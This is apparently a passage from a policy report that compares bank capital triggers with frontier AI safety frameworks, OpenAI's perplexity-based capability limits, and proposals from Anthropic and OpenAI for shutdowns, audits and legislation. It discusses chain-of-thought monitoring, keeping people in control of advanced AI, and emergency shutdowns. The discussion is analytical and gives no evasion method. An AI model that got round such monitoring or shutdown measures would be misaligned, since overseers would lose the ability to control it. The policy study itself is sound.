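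Capital is roughly what a bank owns minus what it owes, so it absorbs losses before they reach depositors or the government's deposit insurance fund. Regulators measure it in several ways, and the table gives the two simplest: total capital as a share of assets weighted by risk, and the *leverage ratio*, which is core capital as a share of unweighted assets.

| Category | Risk-weighted ratio | Leverage ratio | What the rules compel |
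|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | At least 10% | At least 5% | No special restrictions |
| Adequately capitalised | At least 8% | At least 4% | The bank needs permission to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 4% | It must file a plan to restore its capital and limit its growth |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 3% | Regulators must impose further measures, such as a sale of shares or new management |
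| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of assets or less | (same test) | Regulators must generally close it or take control within 90 days |

A bank must pass every test to stay in one of the top two categories, and failing any one test is enough to put it in a lower category. Regulators can also treat a bank as one category worse if it is run unsafely, but they can't put it in the lowest category this way. They can postpone closure beyond 90 days, but must justify doing so.

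### Why capital gives a late signal

A bank's reported capital falls only when the bank records a loss, which may be long after it made the bad loan. Suppose a bank has $1 billion of assets and $60 million of capital. Its loans to builders will lose $70 million, so it is already insolvent, but it records only $10 million of the losses each quarter.

| Months later | Recorded capital | Leverage ratio | Category |
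|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $60 million | 6.0% | Well capitalised |
| 3 | $50 million | 5.1% | Well capitalised |
| 6 | $40 million | 4.1% | Adequately capitalised |
| 9 | $30 million | 3.1% | Undercapitalised |
| 12 | $20 million | 2.1% | Significantly undercapitalised |
| 15 | $10 million | 1.1% | Critically undercapitalised |

The bank has to file a recovery plan after nine months, and the 90-day deadline for closing the bank starts after fifteen. In the meantime, its managers might make riskier loans to try to recover its losses, knowing that the insurance fund would bear much of any further loss.

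From 2008 to 2010, 322 insured banks failed, and the deposit insurance fund fell from $52.4 billion at the end of 2007 to minus $20.9 billion at the end of 2009. In June 2011, the GAO reported that the use of prompt corrective action had grown tenfold since 2008. Every bank that went through the process because of low capital and then failed had cost the fund money. As a share of assets, these losses were similar to those from failed banks that had not gone through it.

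These findings are strong evidence that the triggers came too late to prevent losses at the banks that failed, but they don't show that the scheme achieved nothing. A bank that raised money in time to avoid a lower category would not appear among the failures, and the banks that failed without going through the process may have differed in other ways from those that went through it.

The GAO found that other signs gave earlier warning, including poor earnings, bad loans and heavy lending to a single sector. It recommended that regulators consider adding triggers that would force earlier action. But early signs are usually less certain. Many banks with heavy property lending survive, so restricting them all would also restrict a great deal of sound lending.

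Silicon Valley Bank shows how quickly a bank can pass through the whole scale. It still counted as well capitalised when customers withdrew $42 billion on 9 March 2023, and regulators closed it the next day. Accounting rules had allowed it to leave large bond losses out of its capital. A scale based mainly on quarterly reports could not have kept up with a two-day run.

### Automatic triggers or discretion

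Regulators already had a good deal of discretion, so the GAO's report may not support giving them more. They had often identified problems at banks long before the banks failed, but they used their enforcement powers inconsistently. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it collapsed. Both there and in the GAO's cases, supervisors had noticed the danger while capital ratios still looked acceptable, but had not acted firmly enough.

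A regulator may prefer to delay closing a bank even when delay is worse for others. Suppose that closing a bank today would cost the insurance fund $10 million. If the regulator waits six months, there is a 40 per cent chance that the bank recovers and costs the fund nothing, and a 60 per cent chance that the loss grows to $30 million. The expected cost of waiting is $18 million, so the fund would do better if the bank closed today. But if the regulator closes the bank, the owners will certainly complain and a senator might too, while waiting offers a 40 per cent chance of never having to explain a failure. The regulator might make the same choice again six months later.

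A mandatory trigger limits this. Even a late trigger is useful, because it stops an insolvent bank from staying open for years, as many did in the 1980s. Bankers can also anticipate the trigger, which gives them a reason to raise capital before they reach it.

The three scales combine rules and judgement differently.

| | Nuclear classes | Pandemic phases, 2009 | Bank capital categories |
|---|---|---|---|
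| Speed | 15 minutes to declare, 15 more to notify | 47 days from international emergency to phase 6 | Mainly quarterly figures, with up to 90 days to act at the lowest level |
| Clarity of measure | High, while the instruments work | High for spread, with no measure of severity | Exact ratios, but they depend on when banks record losses |
| Room for discretion | Mainly to declare sooner | WHO's director-general decided after taking advice | Some choice of measures, and power to treat a bank as one category worse |
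| Record | Many drills, few serious accidents | One pandemic, then replacement | Heavy use after 2008, with large losses |

The speed of response under each system partly reflects how fast the hazard develops. A reactor core can suffer damage within hours, while a bank with bad loans usually declines over months. Bank capital triggers work worst when a bank declines much faster than that, as happened in 2023. An AI alert threshold would have the same problem if a model's capabilities suddenly jumped.

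Nuclear plants probably have the best division between rules and judgement. The director must act when a threshold is reached, but can use judgement to act sooner. The bank rules come fairly close, since regulators can intervene early but must eventually close a failing bank. In 2009, WHO had criteria for phase 6 but no deadline for applying them, so officials could delay the declaration while they argued about its effect on the public.

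Mandatory consequences also give people a reason to distort the measure. A bank can delay reporting a loss to stay in a higher capital category. A nuclear plant's operator has the same motive to avoid declaring an emergency, but less opportunity, because the plant's instruments keep records and NRC inspectors work at the site every day.

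## Outside assessments and proposals for a common scale

In the United States, AI companies don't need a regulator's approval for the danger levels they use. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviews nuclear plants' emergency classes, but most of the comparable scrutiny of AI companies' frameworks has come from non-profits, which read and compare them. By late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were also asking for shared standards.

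### What the reviewers found

For the December 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR checked the twelve published policies for nine elements.

| Element | Policies that contain it |
|---|---|
| Deployment safeguards, accountability, a procedure for updates | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds, conditions for halting release, a timetable for evaluations | 9 |
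| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Full elicitation during evaluations | 7 |

A quarter of the companies name no capability thresholds, so it isn't clear when their promises would take effect. A third give no conditions for halting development. Full elicitation is the rarest element, even though a company that skips it may never learn that a model has crossed a threshold.

This count covers whether an element is present, not how strong it is. Based on version 2.2, METR credited Anthropic with having conditions for halting development. Two months later, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause.

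*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes grading each framework from A to F on seven criteria. These cover whether the framework would work if the company followed it, whether the company is likely to follow it, and whether outsiders could judge both. The grades could come from surveys, audits or repeated rounds of expert opinion.

The Future of Life Institute compared eight companies with the EU's code of practice, using frameworks in force in autumn 2025. It looked at whether each company set clear limits on acceptable risk and tied them to tests and safeguards. It found no framework from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. Anthropic and OpenAI described their levels mostly in words, with no clear link between a level and the tests that would show a model had reached it. Meta listed detailed threat scenarios but did not match safeguards to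 them.

xAI relied most on numbers. Its model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. The institute's criticism was that xAI had tied neither number to a threat scenario or to a particular safeguard. The biology limit also measures what the model is willing to say, so a model that could design a pathogen but almost always refused would pass. An exact threshold is an improvement on a vague one only if it measures the danger.

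The companies also use the same words for different rules. OpenAI can sell a High model once its safeguards are good enough, while Meta's rules bar it from releasing one. Microsoft grades models low, medium, high or critical. It would grade a model like Heron high if the model gave meaningful help with a known weapon to someone with a science education, and critical if it significantly lowered the barriers for someone with little skill.

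California's SB 53 and the EU's code both leave developers to define their own levels, so neither creates a common scale. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their thresholds and comply with their own frameworks. The EU's code calls for measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. OpenAI may already need a new tier for cyber offence, because its Tier 3 closely matches the Critical level that Astra has reached.

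### What the documents leave out

A company can fail to follow a good framework, and no review of documents would have revealed that Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off for contractors.

Security is especially hard to judge from outside. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* relays a Financial Times report from December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below level 3 of RAND's five security levels. The Financial Times relied on two unnamed people, and Reuters could not confirm the report. If the report is right, both companies are below the level 4 security that Anthropic recommends for the whole industry.

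A reviewer may also be assessing a document that the company doesn't use in practice. Mowshowitz takes Anthropic's separate compliance framework for SB 53 as a sign that a company will write one document for the law and another for real use. He doubts that a company would find it hard to game a required risk report if it wanted to.

Government testing could fill some of these gaps, but in the United States it has been voluntary and largely secret. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the administration finalised a framework by the start of August 2026 but had not published it by mid-September. An executive order asks companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Neither side has to publish the results or say whether a company took part, so outsiders cannot tell what tests a model had to pass.

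### OpenAI's capability limits

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a shared scale based on perplexity. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he reports the logarithm of perplexity on a set of OpenAI's own code that the models had not seen in training. The calculation is

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N,

where *N* is the number of tokens in the test and each *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that predicted every token with certainty would score 0. The third column of the table converts the scores into the number of equally likely choices they represent, assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

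| Model | Log-perplexity | Equally likely choices | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model | 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Further transformative abilities, as yet unknown |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit that none of them will cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour much better. One possible milestone for that improvement is a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought. He thinks that as soon as 2027, AI could produce many advances in quick succession in *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, and that monitoring is unlikely to improve as fast.

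Pachocki acknowledges that nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which score. This makes it hard to justify any particular number as the limit. But this unpredictability is also his reason for having a limit, because companies may not be testing for the next dangerous ability when it arrives.

Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes the figures but points out that models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a page of code equally well, and the sum in the formula comes to −800 for both. If one splits the page into 1,000 tokens and the other into 900, they score 0.80 and 0.89, and the second score is close to GPT-4's. Dividing by the number of characters would remove this difference. It would not correct for differences in training data, since a model that had seen more code would do better on a code test whatever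 its general ability.

Pachocki replies that laboratories can find ways to compare their models if they agree to be open about them. According to HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開、2027年の技術革新ラッシュを見据え開発制限を提唱* (2026), Microsoft has already attempted one comparison. It measured its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test and got 0.819, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. So a second company can use the test, but a shared limit would need a test that outsiders could also run.

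A more serious problem is that perplexity does not capture gains made after pretraining. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's figures show little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later and is far better at long, difficult problems. A limit based on perplexity alone would have treated them as nearly the same model.

The scale may also become harder to read as models improve. Some uncertainty in any text is unavoidable, and nobody knows how much. If the lowest possible score were 0.60, a fall from 0.80 to 0.70 would remove half of a model's avoidable error, and a further fall to 0.65 would remove half of what remained. Equal drops in the score would then represent larger and larger gains in ability, so each new threshold would have to be closer to the last.

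Perplexity has an advantage over computing power, another simple measure of scale. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, argued that much of the recent acceleration comes from using computing power more efficiently. Unlike a limit on computing power, perplexity would reflect those gains if they improved pretraining.

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman included the idea in a broader proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to have to prove their safeguards at each threshold, and they want evolving limits on how smart AI becomes relative to people. They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding. Perplexity alone could not set these limits, because it compares models with one another and not with people.

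OpenAI has not settled who would check the scores or enforce the limits. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Pachocki's plan did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. Altman acknowledged in a post quoted by NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) that the idea was high-level and that "the details will matter a lot".

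### Anthropic's proposals for the law

OpenAI and Anthropic had both been more specific when they wrote to California in October. On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom had ordered state agencies to recommend further safety measures for the most powerful AI systems. The Russian-language article *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* compares the two replies.

Anthropic proposed on 15 October that the state's attorney general should be able to ask a court to temporarily suspend a model's release, internal use or further development. An independent review would first have to confirm a risk of catastrophic harm. Developers would publish a risk report at least every six months and include internal models much more capable than their public ones. A state-run fund would pay the reviewers so that they would not depend on fees from the companies they were judging.

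In its letter of 20 October, OpenAI proposed making companies responsible for emergency shutdowns. Developers would have to build shutdown mechanisms and use them when a serious threat arose, which might mean halting training, isolating an agent, cutting its network access or suspending a service. Companies that supply computing power or run the models would share the duty for whatever they control. OpenAI warned that a developer cannot always shut down copies of a model whose weights it has published.

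Court action and shutdown mechanisms suit different dangers. The attack on Hugging Face lasted three days, and an attorney general could hardly have commissioned a review and persuaded a judge in that time. A shutdown mechanism is fast enough, but it works only if the company uses it. A court is more useful against a lasting hazard, such as a model that a company keeps in use despite weak safeguards. Anthropic also wants technical *circuit breakers* that could contain a problem at the level of one agent, one customer or a whole model.

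Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, went further on 30 November and outlined five principles for legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets them out for companies at or near the frontier:

1. Companies assess the risks when they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release, and disclose serious incidents.
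2. Government agencies or licensed third parties test and audit models, and the authorities can block those that pose an unacceptable risk.
3. Independent evaluators inside each company get access close to an employee's.
4. A company waits 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, and an agency can extend the wait.
5. The authorities can block training or deployment when a model reaches a certain level of capability without safety and security to match.

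Only the last principle would create something like a common scale. It has the same form as an if-then commitment, but a public authority could enforce it. The waiting period needs less measurement, but somebody still has to decide which models are capable enough to trigger it.

The table compares the four proposals.

| Proposal | Who sets the level | What is measured | Who verifies | Who can stop a model |
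|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic to California, October | No scale; a risk of catastrophic harm is the trigger | Developers' claims about safety | Independent reviewers, paid from a state-run fund | A court, at the attorney general's request |
| OpenAI to California, October | California and the federal standards institute, NIST, would write evaluation standards | Safety evidence, and compliance with rules | Technical assessors and separate auditors | Developers and others, for what they control |
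| OpenAI, November | Developers, by agreement | Perplexity and other evaluations, with monitorability first | Not specified | Not specified |
| Amodei, November | The law, or agencies applying it | Capability, and whether safety and security match it | Agencies, licensed third parties and evaluators inside companies | The authorities |

### The main objections

The best argument for OpenAI's voluntary route is that companies could agree on a limit sooner than lawmakers could pass one. Newsom's order imposed no new requirements and only sought advice by 16 November. Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that federal lawmakers were preparing to debate AI again when the new Congress convened in January. If Pachocki is right about 2027, a law could come after the models it was meant to cover. Altman sees the White House accord that six companies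 signed in September as a place to start.

InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei welcomes the accord but argues that voluntary promises are too fragile, because a single company going back on its commitments could put the public at risk. Anthropic's own abandoned pledge supports his point. A voluntary limit could still be useful while Congress works on legislation, and lawmakers could later adopt whatever measure the companies had tested.

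A federal law might also displace stronger state laws. In 2025, supporters of *preemption* tried to stop states from regulating AI without creating any federal rules to replace state ones, and Amodei publicly opposed them. He now wants federal law to set a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz agrees, and would allow preemption only for the specific things a federal law already covers.

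Fifty states could define fifty different thresholds, which would defeat the purpose of a common scale. States could avoid this by keeping the federal levels and requiring stricter safeguards at each one. Amodei would also leave existing liability law in place, so a company that complied with every rule could still have to pay for harm caused by its carelessness. This would give companies a reason to do more than their level requires.

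Some critics object that the companies are writing rules for themselves. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, as saying that established firms with large legal teams would shape the rules and keep others out. He adds that Amodei has no plan for controlling the officials who would have the power to stop a model.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has drawn accusations of regulatory capture. His principles would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so they would not burden an ordinary start-up, though they could make it harder for one to catch up. Anthropic's October draft also partly addresses the complaint about officials, because the attorney general would have to convince a judge. A rule that let an agency act alone would need a similar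 check.

Verification may be the weakest part of all the plans. Mowshowitz reports that the companies have not given the evaluators now working inside them the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. An inspector who sees only what the company chooses to share can do little more than a reader of its published framework. A law could require fuller access and punish leaks, which is harder to do through a private agreement.

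Other critics think a graded scale is the wrong remedy. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw AI "too powerful for humans to control". The bill would in effect set a single level that no company may reach. Amodei rejects stopping development because authoritarian states might then build such systems first. He would use export controls to protect the American lead over China and use part of that lead to proceed more cautiously. A ban would avoid arguments about which safeguards are good enough, but regulators would still need a way to tell that a model was close to the forbidden level before it was built.
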